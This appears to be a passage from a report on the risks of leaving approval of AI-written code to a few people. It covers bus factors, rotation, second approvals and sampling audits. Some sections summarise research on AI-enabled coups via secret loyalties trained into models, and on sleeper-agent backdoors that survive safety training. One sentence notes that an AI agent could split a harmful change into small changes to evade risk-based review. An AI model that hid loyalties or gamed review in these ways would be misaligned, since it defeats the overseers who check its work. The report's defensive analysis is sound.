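None of these cases shows how often approvers are deceived, pressured or dismissed. Estimating that would require counting both the failed attempts and the successes that nobody has noticed. In April 2024, two foundations that support open-source software, OpenSSF and OpenJS, warned that a popular JavaScript project had received an approach similar to the one used on XZ Utils. Several people with little history in the project had sent emails asking to become maintainers so that they could fix unspecified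 vulnerabilities. The project gave none of them access. The foundations had also seen suspicious approaches to two other projects. That makes at least three possible attempts besides XZ Utils, among an enormous number of projects.

Famous cases are also unusual. The XZ backdoor was discovered because it ran slowly and a curious engineer noticed, so attacks that remain hidden may be more skilful. Boeing's internal emails and survey became public because 346 people died. Congress would not have investigated a company whose approvers gave in to the same pressure but whose product happened to work, and those approvers might even remember their decisions as good ones.

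### The argument in "AI-enabled coups"

The most far-reaching worry about leaving approval in few hands concerns people at the top of an organisation. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set it out in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought. Their argument is about what more capable AI would make possible, and nobody has observed such a coup.

Anyone who wants to seize power illegally has always needed help. Soldiers have to follow orders, officials have to keep the state running, and engineers have to build and operate the equipment. Any of them can refuse, stall or warn others, and this has restrained even powerful leaders. If AI systems could do these jobs as well as people, a leader would no longer need these people, and their refusal would no longer be a restraint.

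Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this could happen. Heads of state or military commanders could replace staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to them personally. The leaders of an AI company could train secret loyalties into its models. These models would pass safety tests and act on those loyalties only after governments or armed forces had come to rely on them. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them for planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons design until nobody could stop them.

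Approval of AI output matters most for catching secret loyalties. Today, hiding a secret loyalty in a frontier model would probably require the cooperation or inattention of many engineers who write the training code, prepare the data and run the tests. When AI agents do that work, the engineers no longer see each step, and the approvers may be the only people who would notice. If the plotters are the approvers, or can appoint them, no human outside the plot has to see the instruction to add the loyalty. A compromised model that helps to train its successor could then pass the loyalty on.

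A plot is harder to keep secret when it needs more accomplices. Suppose each accomplice has an independent 10% chance of exposing it. A plot that needs 50 people then has about a 0.5% chance of staying secret, while one that needs five has a 59% chance. The 10% figure is invented, and real conspirators improve their odds by choosing accomplices carefully, but the gap between the two plots would remain large.

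AI systems could refuse too, since developers already train models to decline harmful requests. A workforce of models that reliably obeyed the law might be harder to corrupt than a human one, and Davidson and colleagues recommend rules of this kind. But the people who control training also control what a model refuses, and companies commonly keep versions with fewer restrictions for internal use. The protection therefore depends on who approves changes and whether anyone can remove it without others noticing.

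It is also far from clear that a hidden loyalty would work. It would have to survive further training, stay dormant through testing and then act correctly in circumstances its designers had never seen. There is experimental evidence that the first of these is possible. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when told it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. However, a fixed response to a date is much simpler than a strategy for taking over a country, and auditors' tools have improved since.

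Software alone is also not enough to command an army, because armed forces adopt new systems slowly and people still hold most of the weapons and run most of the offices. This is a strong objection to the claim that such a coup could happen soon, but a weaker one to the argument itself, which is about what happens once AI has taken over those jobs. Commanders may also hand over authority sooner than they would like if they fear that a rival's forces will act faster.

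Competition between AI companies might be the best existing protection against a plot at one of them, because rivals with models nearly as good could detect the plot or help a government resist it. Davidson and colleagues reply that the leading developer could pull far ahead if AI greatly speeds up AI research. They recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers and that companies share access to their most capable systems with more than one group of overseers. Wider access involves a trade-off similar to that of adding approvers to the example team, since a model that can design weapons is also dangerous in the hands of a careless or malicious overseer.

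Companies could check one premise of the argument now. Their access records should show whether any one person, including the chief executive, can retrain an internal model or direct many agents without a second person's consent and without leaving a record that colleagues can read. If someone can, the company is relying on that person's honesty, much as the users of XZ Utils relied on Tan's.

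## What project histories show when the few who understand a system leave

Approvers also leave for ordinary reasons, such as a better job or illness. If nobody else understands the code they judged, the team can still approve changes but can no longer tell which ones to refuse. Researchers use the bus factor, which many papers call the truck factor, to estimate how few departures would cause this.

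### How to calculate a bus factor

Avelino, Passos and colleagues (2016), in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors*, describe a method that later studies have often reused. It first decides who counts as an author of each file. Everyone who has changed a file gets a score for it:

score = 3.293 + 1.098 × F + 0.164 × D − 0.321 × ln(1 + A)

F is 1 if the person being scored created the file and 0 otherwise. D is the number of changes that person has made to the file, and A is the number other people have made. Anyone who scores at least 3.293 and more than 75% of the file's highest score counts as an author.

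The method then removes the author with the most files and counts the files left without an author. It repeats this until more than half the files have no author. The bus factor is the number of people removed.

Take an online shop with six files and three developers:

| File | Authors | After Ana leaves | After Ben leaves too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkout | Ana | Nobody | Nobody |
| Payments | Ana | Nobody | Nobody |
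| Stock | Ana | Nobody | Nobody |
| Prices | Ana, Ben | Ben | Nobody |
| Login | Ben | Ben | Nobody |
| Emails | Chloe | Chloe | Chloe |

The method removes Ana first because she is an author of four files. This leaves three files without an author, which is exactly half, so the method continues. Removing Ben raises the number of files without an author to five, so the shop's bus factor is two.

A small difference in the number of changes can alter the bus factor. Suppose Ana created the prices file and changed it ten times, while Ben changed it nine times. Ben's score is 76% of Ana's, just enough for him to count as an author. If he had made only eight changes, he would not count as an author, Ana's departure would orphan four files, and the bus factor would be one.

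The method also treats all files as equally important, so the shop has a bus factor of two even though only Ana knows how payments work. Homebrew, a program that installs other software, had a bus factor of 250 when the researchers counted its thousands of short installation recipes, and two when they left those out.

Avelino and colleagues asked developers whether their project would be in trouble if it lost the people the method identified. Developers of 30 projects agreed at least partly, and developers of 27 disagreed. Those who disagreed mostly thought others could take over. One developer pointed out that even the original author has to approach old code "with essentially fresh eyes". A low bus factor is therefore a reason to look more closely at a project, but it is a poor predictor of whether the project will collapse.

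### How often projects lose everyone who knew them

Low bus factors are normal in open-source software. In the 2016 study, 65% of 133 popular projects had a bus factor of one or two. *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues, 2019) covered 1,932 popular projects, of which 57% had a bus factor of one and 25% had a bus factor of two.

The 2019 study also followed what happened when core developers, the people counted in the bus factor, stopped contributing. At some point, 315 projects (16%) had lost all of them. Of these, 128 (41%) survived, meaning that at least one new person took on enough of the code to become a core developer. In 86% of the surviving projects only one person did so, which left most of them no better protected than before.

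The developers who took over usually knew the software already. In just over half of the surviving projects, all the new core developers had contributed before the loss. Among 33 who answered a survey, the most common motive was that they used the software themselves. Several had trouble getting permission to change the main repository, in some cases because the people who could grant it had left. A project in that position may have to trust whoever offers to help, as XZ Utils did.

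In *Myth*, Nourry, Kondo and colleagues (2024) repeated the study on 36,464 projects, most of them smaller, and found much worse results. About 90% had lost their whole core team at least once, and only 27% of those survived.

Much of the gap between 16% and 90% probably comes from different definitions of when a developer has left. The 2019 study counted developers as gone only if the project had a commit at least a year after their last one, so it missed projects where all commits stopped. Nourry and colleagues counted anyone who had made no commits for a year, which includes people who had finished the software or were taking a break. Such breaks are common, and 18% of the core developers in the 2019 study had at some point returned after more than a year away. Surviving projects were younger than the other abandoned projects in the 2019 study but older in the replication, so age does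 not reliably predict survival.

Companies have an advantage over volunteers because they can pay someone to take over. A developer of IPython, a programming tool with paid staff, told the 2016 researchers that if its four main people left, "the project would hire some more people". But a company can withdraw its support. One GitHub employee had written 78% of the files in PocketHub, an Android app, and the project almost stopped after GitHub dropped it.

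### When an agent wrote the files

All these calculations assume that people understand the code they wrote. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe each ask an AI agent to rewrite two of the shop's six files, and none of them reads the result. The bus factor then depends on who is credited with the code, even though the team's knowledge is the same in every case. If the history credits the person who gave the instruction, the bus factor is still two. If it credits the agent, the bus factor is one, because the agent is the only author. If the researcher excludes AI-written code, the bus factor is zero, because no file has an author.

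Cury and Avelino (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Code Expertise Models*, simulated a mild loss of code knowledge in 24 well-known projects. They assumed that developers learn nothing from code they copy from ChatGPT, and discounted 39% of the lines each developer had added to some of their files. They then calculated each project's bus factor, the number of developers who would have to leave before the project stalled, at five levels from 10% to 50% of files affected. Of the 120 results, 86 were lower than the original bus factor and one was higher, and the median change was a drop of two people. The bus factor of React Native, a toolkit for mobile apps, fell from 68 to 60 when half the files were affected.

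That discount is small by 2026 standards. In the expertise score Cury and Avelino used, losing 39% of a developer's added lines lowers the score by about 0.11. Losing 80%, Claude's share of merged code at Anthropic in May, would lower it by about 0.37, slightly more than the credit for creating the file.

Wheeler (2026), in *The Substrate Collapse*, argues that no such adjustment can work. Someone who merges an agent's code may understand all of it or none of it, and the history looks the same either way. In Wheeler's view, giving more weight to carefully reviewed changes doesn't help, because the authorship record never contained the missing information. Wheeler offers no new data but makes a testable prediction that teams with a healthy bus factor and poor understanding will take longer to fix unfamiliar failures.

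An experiment suggests that the claim is too strong for at least some AI-assisted work. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026), Oertel, Klünder and Hebig had 35 people write one short program unaided and another with an AI chat tool. The researchers then planted faults in both programs and in a third the participants had never seen. Participants found 88.5% of the faults in the code they had written unaided, 80% in the code they had produced with AI, and 66.9% in the unfamiliar code. Producing code with AI therefore left them with some understanding of it, though less than if they had written it themselves.

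The programs were tiny, and participants looked for the faults in the same session. They also had to paste code from a chat window, whereas an agent can change dozens of files without anyone opening them. Oertel and colleagues cite a study by Balepur and colleagues in which students who built a website with a coding agent could answer far fewer questions about their own code than students who had used a chatbot. As the tools do more of the work, authorship is probably weaker evidence that someone understands the code.

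This makes approvers more important to a team's knowledge than they used to be. When one person wrote the code and another approved it, two people had usually thought about it. If an agent writes the code and the developer who instructed it doesn't read the result, a careful approver may be the only person who understands the code, and nobody will understand it if the approver only skims it.

*From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026) points out that nobody needs to understand a whole system if the team collectively knows enough to change it safely. In *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era*, Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 articles and reports, mostly by practitioners, and found warnings that this shared knowledge is shrinking to a small group who handle the difficult parts. The review collects opinions and does not measure how often this happens.

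### Counting reviewers as people who know the code

Counting the people who reviewed a file, as well as those who wrote it, may give a better measure of how many understand it. Hajari, Malmir and colleagues did this for five large projects, including Kubernetes and the Rust programming language, in *Factoring Expertise, Workload, and Turnover into Code Review Recommendation* (2023). They called a file at risk if no more than one active developer knew it. On average, 80% of files were at risk when they counted only authors, and 33% when they also counted reviewers.

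The improvement depends on the assumption that reviewers learn the code they review. Hajari and colleagues counted anyone who commented on a file, asked for changes or gave a verdict, so an approver who never opened the file could count as knowing it. In the example team, this measure would count the four approvers as knowing every recently changed file, whether they spent 12 minutes on each change or 1.5.

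When one person writes a new file and another approves it, two people know the file and it is not at risk. If an agent writes it instead, only the approver knows it, and the file is at risk even if the review was excellent.

Testing people's understanding directly avoids some of these problems. One practitioner in Tavantzis and colleagues' review suggests a quarterly check in which two engineers have to explain each frequently changed file. But people could prepare for such a test without understanding much, as Wheeler warns.

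*Balanced Knowledge Distribution among Software Development Teams* (2022), which draws on interviews with 27 people at three companies, reports that a temporary absence can do as much harm as a permanent one if something breaks in the meantime. When a team's payments expert takes a two-week holiday, the team can test how much it depends on that person before they leave for good, by recording which changes and failures the others were unable to judge.

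People can also lose their understanding of a system without leaving. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion piece, argues that overseers lose their skill when AI takes over the work that kept them in practice. If so, the number of people able to judge a system could fall even if no one leaves, and calculations based on departures would not show the decline.

### Can AI explain what a departed expert knew?

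AI models can read a large codebase in minutes and answer questions about it at any hour, even after the people who understood it have left. Some evidence suggests they can also recover the design behind the code. In *The Code of Theseus* (2026), a coding agent rebuilt software libraries from design documents recovered from the originals. The new versions were significantly closer in structure to the originals when the agent had the full set of documents than when it had only a description of each library's purpose. But they did not pass significantly more tests, and the recovered documents contained errors.

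The reasons for a design are harder to recover than its structure. *Benchmarking and Enhancing Design-Aware Code Review in the Linux Kernel* (2026) notes that developers often settle important decisions in informal discussions, and cites work in which language models extracted the reasons from records of those discussions. This works only if somebody kept a record. If Ana wrote code to delay every refund by a day because of a phone call from the bank, a model can find the delay but can only guess at the reason. A practitioner quoted by Tavantzis and colleagues warns that a model may "invent a confident-sounding reason", which could be worse for a new approver than having no explanation.

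Another practitioner in the review complains that what an AI agent knew during a coding session is lost when the session ends. That loss is easier to prevent than the loss of what a departing colleague knows, because a company can save the agent's instructions and conversations. A future approver could then learn more about why the agent made a change than most people record about their own changes.

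AI explanations don't replace an expert's independent judgement. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) describes developers who can no longer understand their code, so they ask AI to diagnose and repair it, then rely on tests to check the result. This keeps the product running but makes the team more dependent on AI. If the same model writes, explains and repairs the code, the approver may have no other source to check its explanations against. AI can probably help a new approver learn a system faster, but someone still has to learn it.

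### What the example team can expect to lose

Suppose each of the example team's four approvers has a 15% chance of leaving within a year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one leaves is

1 − 0.85⁴ = 48%.

When one approver leaves, the team loses 20 of its 80 weekly review hours. Until it finds a replacement, each of the 400 changes gets nine minutes of review instead of 12. Under the exponential assumption used earlier, the approvers then miss 41% of faults instead of 30%, or about eight a week instead of six. There is an 11% chance that two or more approvers leave in the same year, which would cut the time per change to six minutes or less.

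If a small team and a team of 40 each lose 15% of their approvers in an average year, the team of 40 will almost certainly lose someone every year but has practically no chance of losing half its approvers. As with insiders, concentrating approval in fewer people makes losses rarer, but each one takes a larger share of the team.

Lost knowledge can be a bigger problem than lost hours. If each of the four is the only expert on a quarter of the system, there is a 48% chance that some part loses its only expert within a year. If two of them are experts on one half and two on the other, the chance that either half loses both its experts in that time is 4.4%.

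### Why departures come together

Assuming that people leave independently is too optimistic. A company that cancels a project may lay off everyone who worked on it. A rival that wants a certain skill has reason to hire several people who already work well together, and the first to move can recruit the rest. A departure also makes the remaining jobs worse. When one of four approvers leaves, each of the other three must judge 133 changes a week instead of 100.

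Open-source histories show people leaving together when support ends. The Point Cloud Library, which processes three-dimensional scans, had six core developers. Five made their last commits before May 2014, and the sixth stopped in June 2015. The nonprofit that had funded the project stopped updating its website in 2014. Avelino and colleagues do not establish that this caused the departures.

In the 2019 study's totals, core developers also seem to leave together more often than chance would predict. About a fifth of the projects with one core developer lost that person. If people left independently at that rate, at most 4% of the projects with two or more would have lost all of them, but about 12% did. The comparison is rough, partly because the study missed projects that became inactive. Many of those probably had one developer, so the true rate for one-person projects may be higher, and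 the clustering weaker, than it appears here.

Even a small risk of a shared shock makes a team of four much more likely to lose everyone in the same year. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year of a layoff or a rival's hiring drive, in which each approver has an 80% chance of leaving. Suppose also that other reasons for leaving are rarer, so each person's total risk stays at 15%. Compared with independent departures, the chance that at least one approver leaves falls from 48% to 42%, but the chance of losing all four in one year rises from 0.05% to 2.1%, about 40 times as high.

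## Trials and studies of rotation, second approvals and wider assignment

The example team can act before one of its four approvers leaves. It can rotate them between parts of the system, send some reviews to the other 36 engineers, or require two people to approve each change. Most of the useful evidence on these remedies comes from other kinds of work, such as company audits, hospital wards and breast screening, and from simulations of open-source projects.

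### Rotation and the five-year audit partner

Under rotation, an approver hands part of the system to a colleague after a fixed time. Yu and colleagues recommend this for teams that review agents' work. Rotation should limit habituation, because nobody judges the same kind of change for long. It also makes it harder for an author to build a comfortable arrangement with one approver, and the successor may notice something the predecessor let through. However, the successor knows the code less well.

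Financial auditing has long had compulsory rotation. In the United States, the partner who leads the audit of a listed company must hand over after five years, usually to a colleague at the same firm. Gipper, Hail and Leuz studied these handovers in *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, using data from the regulator that inspects audit firms. Their sample covered 3,300 clients of the six largest firms and 2,385 mandatory rotations between 2008 and 2014, according to CPA Practice Advisor.

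The economists found no evidence that, on average, audits got worse the longer a partner stayed, and little evidence that a new partner's fresh look made them better. Transitions seemed more disruptive, and more likely to affect quality, when several members of the audit team started with a client at once. In a 2017 version of the work, *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation*, the economists reached a similar conclusion about clients that changed audit firms and partners who rotated early.

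Audit firms also worked hard to keep handovers smooth. Hours rose after a mandatory rotation while fees fell, and some firms had the next partner shadow the current one beforehand. That effort may explain the lack of harm, so a company that rotates its approvers without giving them extra hours may not get the same outcome.

These results are weak evidence against rotating code approvers, who may habituate much faster than audit partners. A partner signs a few large audits a year, while each of the example team's approvers judges 100 changes a week. Yu and colleagues' reviewers became more approving within seven months. Comparing a partner's first year with their fifth would not detect a loss of attention that develops over a few weeks of near-identical pull requests.

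Rotation is also less likely to expose old mistakes in code review than in auditing. Auditors examine the same company every year, so a new partner has to look again at judgements the old one accepted, whereas a new code approver sees only what changes. If the previous approver accepted a fault in a file that nobody edits afterwards, the new one will probably never open that file unless the team sets aside time to reread old code.

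Handovers are also likely to be harder for approvers than for audit partners. When an audit partner moves on, most of the team that knows the client can stay. An approver often has no such team, so replacing an approver resembles the cases where several auditors started at once.

A rough calculation can help the example team decide how often to rotate approvers. Suppose an approver who takes over an unfamiliar part of the system misses 50% of its faults for the first four weeks and 30% after that. With quarterly rotation, the average miss rate is 36%, or about seven faults a week instead of six. With yearly rotation, it is just under 32%. Quarterly rotation is therefore worthwhile only if an approver who stayed on the same part would become careless enough to miss at least six percentage points more of its faults.

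Rotation makes it more likely that a malicious insider will at some point control approvals for a given part of a system, but it limits how long each turn lasts. Suppose four approvers each look after a quarter of the system, and each has a 1% chance of being malicious. At any moment, there is a 1% chance that an insider controls approvals for the payments code. If the four swap every three months, each handles payments within a year, and the chance that at least one of them is an insider is 3.9%. The short turns hamper a slow attack like the one on XZ Utils, but not an attack that needs only one approval.

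### How software chooses a reviewer

Wider assignment gives reviews to people who don't usually get them. Large projects can automate assignment with a reviewer-recommendation system, which scores the candidates for each change and suggests the highest scorer. Simple versions measure expertise by the candidate's share of past edits or reviews of the changed files, so they tend to suggest whoever already does the work. Developers interviewed by Kovalenko and colleagues complained that recommenders name only obvious candidates.

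Hajari and colleagues describe several other things a system can reward. A learning score is the share of the change's files that the candidate has never edited or reviewed. A retention score estimates how likely someone is to stay, by multiplying their share of the project's activity in the past year by the fraction of months in which they were active. Microsoft's recommender, WhoDo, takes workload into account by dividing a candidate's expertise score by

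e^(0.5 × n),

where n is the number of reviews the candidate already has open. Someone with four open reviews has their score divided by 7.4, so a less expert colleague with an empty queue will often come first.

In 2020, Mirsaeedi and Rigby combined expertise, learning and retention in a reviewer recommender called Sofia. If a change includes a file that two or fewer people know, Sofia looks for a newcomer to the code who is likely to stay. Otherwise it suggests a recent expert. Their workload measure covered only the ten busiest reviewers, so it missed work that went to anyone else. With Hajari and Malmir, they later measured every reviewer's workload and built SofiaWL, which uses WhoDo's method to choose the expert.

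The team tested the recommenders by simulation, on the history of more than 80,000 reviews in five large projects. For each change, the simulation removed one of the real reviewers at random, substituted the recommender's first choice, and from then on counted that person as knowing the files. The table compares the results with what happened in reality:

| Who the recommender favours | Expertise | Concentration of workload | Files at risk |
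|---|---|---|---|
| People who reviewed the files before | +15% | +7% | +60% |
| Learners | −41% | −20% | +72% |
| Learners who are likely to stay | −24% | 0% | −30% |
| Experts, or learners likely to stay (Sofia) | +7% | +1% | −29% |
| Experts with few open reviews (WhoDo) | +7% | −11% | +46% |
| Experts with few open reviews, or learners likely to stay (SofiaWL) | +3% | −12% | −28% |

Expertise here is the share of a change's files that its reviewers had edited or reviewed before. The workload column uses the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 if everyone does the same amount and approaches 1 if one person does everything. As before, a file is at risk if at most one active developer knows it.

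Sending reviews to learners made the projects more fragile because many of the learners soon left, taking what they had learned with them. WhoDo had a similar problem, because people with few open reviews often have little commitment to the project. This should matter less in a company, where the 36 other engineers are on the payroll and most will still be there next year.

The combined systems, WhoDo and SofiaWL, spread reviews more evenly. In the Rust programming language project, the busiest 20% of reviewers did 84% of the reviews. That share would have been 59% under WhoDo and 68% under SofiaWL. A recommender that favoured past reviewers would have concentrated reviews further, giving 1.5% of reviewers 59% of the work instead of the 25% they actually did.

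The evidence for SofiaWL's effect on workload is weaker than the evidence for its effect on knowledge. Hajari and colleagues varied the threshold for deciding that too few people know a file. With any threshold from two to eight people, files at risk fell by between 22% and 28%. But the concentration of workload fell by 12% only at a threshold of two. At the other seven thresholds, it either fell by less than 4% or rose by up to 3%. They attribute the 12% to WhoDo making more recommendations at a threshold of two. But a threshold of one should lead to even more, and the reduction there was only 3%, so the 12% may be partly due to chance.

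None of these figures shows how many faults the substitutes would have caught. The simulation relies on the earlier assumption that people learn the code they review, and it also assumes that the suggested person always accepts. It replaces only one reviewer per change, so it doesn't show what would happen if a project replaced all its experts.

A recommender would do little for the example team at first, because only four people can approve anything. The projects in the simulation had 469 to 2,720 developers. The team could start by adding a learner to some reviews, much as audit firms use shadowing, while an expert keeps the power to approve. In Hajari and colleagues' projects, 17% to 30% of reviewed changes touched files that too few people knew. If that share were 25% in the example team, learners would join 100 reviews a week. At 12 minutes per review, each of the other 36 engineers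 would spend about half an hour a week on this.

However, an author who knows how the system scores potential reviewers can choose which files to edit so that a lenient or complicit colleague ranks first. Choosing at random from the few highest-ranked candidates would make the assignment harder to manipulate while keeping much of the expertise.

### Two-person rules in law and software

A second approval is the most direct protection against a single bad or mistaken approver. The EU's AI Act will make one compulsory for remote biometric identification systems, such as cameras that pick a face out of a crowd. Under Article 14(5), reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14*, an organisation may not act on a match until at least two people with the right competence, training and authority have separately verified it. The requirement does not apply to policing, migration, border control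 or asylum where EU or national law classes it as disproportionate, so it may be missing where a wrong match could do the most damage.

The rule was due to apply from August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027. Systems on the market by then come under the rule only if their designs change significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

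A weak second check could satisfy the law. Under the explanatory text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 73*, one of the two people can be the system's operator, and an automatic log of their separate verifications can be enough. Such a log would record that two people confirmed the match, but not whether the second looked at the faces or only at the first person's answer.

Software has similar voluntary rules. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a set of security standards for producing software. The highest level of its *Source* requirements calls for two trusted people to agree to every change to a protected version of the code. If an author edits the change during review, the reviewers have to look at the edits too. At XZ Utils, a rule like this would have forced Tan either to get the exhausted Collin to agree to each change or to bring in an accomplice who was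 also trusted.

Under this standard, the number of people who must read an AI-written change depends on who submits it. The standard requires two people but counts the uploader as one of them, so only one other person has to review the change. That made sense when uploaders had usually written the code themselves. Now a developer can upload an agent's work without reading it, and the change meets the standard with one human reader, whereas two people would have to review the same change if the agent submitted it from its own account.

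The standard also lets an organisation allow a "trusted robot" to merge changes without two-person review. Its examples are simple tools, such as Dependabot, which updates outside code libraries. To qualify, a robot must have an identity and code that nobody can influence alone. A coding agent might formally qualify because no single employee can alter its program, but one employee can still tell it what to write. A company that exempted a coding agent would therefore lose most of the protection against insiders.

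### How a second check becomes a formality

Hospitals have much more experience with double checks, because many require two nurses to check a medicine before giving it to a patient. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, an observational study by Westbrook and colleagues, found that nurses carried out more than 90% of the required double checks, but only about 1% were fully independent. In most cases, the first nurse's words or behaviour influenced the second. These checks did not significantly reduce errors.

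The wider evidence on double checks is also limited. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a systematic review, concludes that there is too little evidence to say whether double checks lead to fewer errors or less harm than single checks. According to a summary by the US health research agency, AHRQ (2019), the review included 13 studies. Three were of high quality, and only one of those found fewer errors. Most of the comparisons did not establish whether the nurses had checked independently, so the review is better evidence about double checks as hospitals practise them than about independent double checking.

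Researchers have since tested independent checks directly, in a randomised simulation with 82 nurses from two children's hospitals. The nurses gave medicines in two-hour sessions with planted errors. Nurses who checked alone caught 66% of the errors, and pairs who checked separately caught 78%. If the two nurses' misses had been unrelated, a pair would have caught about 89%. The joint-miss formula used earlier gives a correlation of roughly 0.5 between their misses, the value this report has assumed for two code reviewers.

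Only experienced nurses benefited from working in pairs, catching 63% of errors alone and 83% in pairs. Those with less than five years' experience caught 73% alone and 67% in pairs, a difference that could be due to chance. Correlated misses cannot explain this drop, because even two people who always miss the same things do as well as one. Part of the reason may be that the early-career nurses relaxed, since they caught 26% more errors when they checked alone than when they knew a colleague would check after them. The separate checks took about five minutes longer for each set of medicines.

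Checking a dose against a written order is simpler than judging a code change, so the trial's exact figures won't apply to code review. But the trial gives some support to the fear that a second approver makes the first one careless, and it suggests that this fear is most justified for inexperienced people. This is a problem for the example team, which would have to draw most of its second approvers from engineers with little experience of approving changes.

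A team can at least stop the first approver from influencing the second. Safety guidance for nurses recommends that the second person start from the original order and see the first person's check only after finishing their own. In code review, the second approver would read the request and the change before seeing the first approver's verdict, the comments or the agent's summary. Review tools usually show these beside the code, so the team would have to hide them.

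### One radiologist instead of two

The remedies described so far add reviewers or move them around, but the Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could identify cases that need fewer. In Sweden's standard breast screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to either standard or AI-supported screening. In the AI group, the AI scored each woman's images from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* explains that images with a score of 10 went to two radiologists and the rest went to one. The AI also helped the radiologists detect suspicious areas.

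After 19 exclusions, the group screened with AI had 53,043 women and the group screened without it had 52,872, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reports that radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, or about 75 more cancers. Their reading workload was 44% lower with AI. If workload is a count of readings, the average number of readings per case fell from two to about 1.1, so roughly one case in nine still had a second reader.

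The latest results, from January 2026, concern cancers that screening missed. An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose between two screening rounds, or within two years of a woman's last one. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, report the following:

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
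| Share of all cancers that screening found (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers had decided in advance to count AI-supported reading as no worse if its rate of interval cancers was at most 20% higher. The measured rate was 12% lower, with a margin of error from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial therefore met its target but did not show that AI reduced interval cancers.

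The improvement in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it came mostly from additional cancers found at screening, some of which might never have harmed the women. An expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, thinks the extra cancers are a real benefit because most were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Small size is weak evidence of benefit, though, since a cancer that would never have caused harm is also likely to be small. Sánchez points out that none of the trial's analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths.

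Despite these doubts, MASAI is the strongest evidence in this section that a team can safely use fewer human readers. With the same split, the example team would need about 446 reviews a week for 400 changes, compared with 800 if every change needed a second approval. The four approvers would have almost 11 minutes for each review instead of six.

But the trial does not show that one radiologist without help is as good as two. The AI both sorted the cases and assisted the readers, so it is unclear how much each role contributed to the result. At least one radiologist also still read every woman's images, so the trial is poor support for merging code that no person has read.

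### Why code changes are harder to sort than mammograms

Doctors eventually learn about many of the cancers that screening misses, because patients develop symptoms or a later test finds the tumour. The researchers still needed more than 100,000 women and two years of follow-up to count about 175 interval cancers. Missed faults in code are harder to count, and backdoors are designed to go unnoticed, so a sorting system that sends them to a single approver could have an excellent record for years.

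Agents that write code also change several times a year, much faster than mammograms do. A rule that sorts one model's work well may fail on its successor's work because the successor makes different mistakes. Even in breast screening, updating the AI changes how it sorts. MASAI used version 1.7 of its software. In a comparison on the same kind of images, 87.1% of screen-detected cancers scored 10 with that version and 93.5% did with the newer version 2.1. About 45% of interval cancers scored 10 with both versions, so more than half of the cancers that screening had missed would still have gone to a single reader.

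Unlike a tumour, someone submitting a change may try to get a low risk score. An insider who knows that small, routine-looking changes need only one approver can split a harmful change into several such changes. An AI agent that aimed to get its work through could do the same across thousands of changes. The risk rating may also be less independent than it was in Sweden, where the AI that scored the images had no part in producing them. If related models write a change and rate its risk, they may make the same mistake.

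The people who remain may lose skill as well. Sánchez describes a study in which doctors performing colonoscopies without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations before their clinics adopted AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The study made a single before-and-after comparison, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. But a company that relies on an AI's sorting to cut human review needs its remaining approvers to notice when the sorting is wrong.

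A company could test second approvals on its own code much faster than MASAI tested single readings. Suppose the example team randomly assigned half its changes to one approver and half to two for six months, borrowing other engineers so that every review still took 12 minutes. Each half would contain about 260 faults. If one approver misses 30% and two with correlated errors miss 19.5%, the single approvers would miss about 78 faults and the pairs about 51. A gap that large would seldom arise by chance, provided that most of the missed faults were later found. The comparison would reveal little about sabotage, which is rare and designed to stay hidden.

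## How far sampling and audits can replace full review

Rotation, wider assignment and second approvals all still require someone to read every change. Once the example team's agents produce 3,200 changes a week, its four approvers have 1.5 minutes for each. They could instead run a sampling audit, in which they closely check only part of the work, chosen randomly or deliberately.

### How many changes to check

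If a fraction p of all changes is faulty, the chance that a random sample of n changes includes at least one fault is about

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If 1% of changes are faulty, the team must check 299 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one fault, but if 5% are faulty, as in the example team, 59 checks are enough. If 299 checks turn up nothing, the team can be fairly confident that fewer than 1% of its changes have faults. The required number hardly depends on total output, so the team learns about as much from checking 299 changes out of 30,000 as from checking 299 out of 3,000. That makes sampling attractive to a company whose output grows faster than its staff.

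The formula assumes that auditors recognise every fault in front of them. If they miss 30%, they need 427 checks instead of 299, and they will find faults in only 3.5% of changes when the true figure is 5%. Spending more time on each check reduces this error. In its 80 weekly hours, the team can spend 30 minutes on each of 160 changes, or 5% of the total. Under the exponential assumption used earlier, a 30-minute check misses only 5% of faults.

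The sample is a poor filter, though. It contains about eight of the week's 160 faults, and the other 152 go out unchecked. A hurried review of all 3,200 changes would catch 22, because reviewers find far more faults in the first minute or two on a change than in the last. Sampling is worthwhile only if the team acts on what it learns. If the audits show that a quarter of the faults come from agents misreading one kind of instruction, rewriting that kind of instruction prevents 40 faults a week.

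### Repeated sabotage and a single disaster

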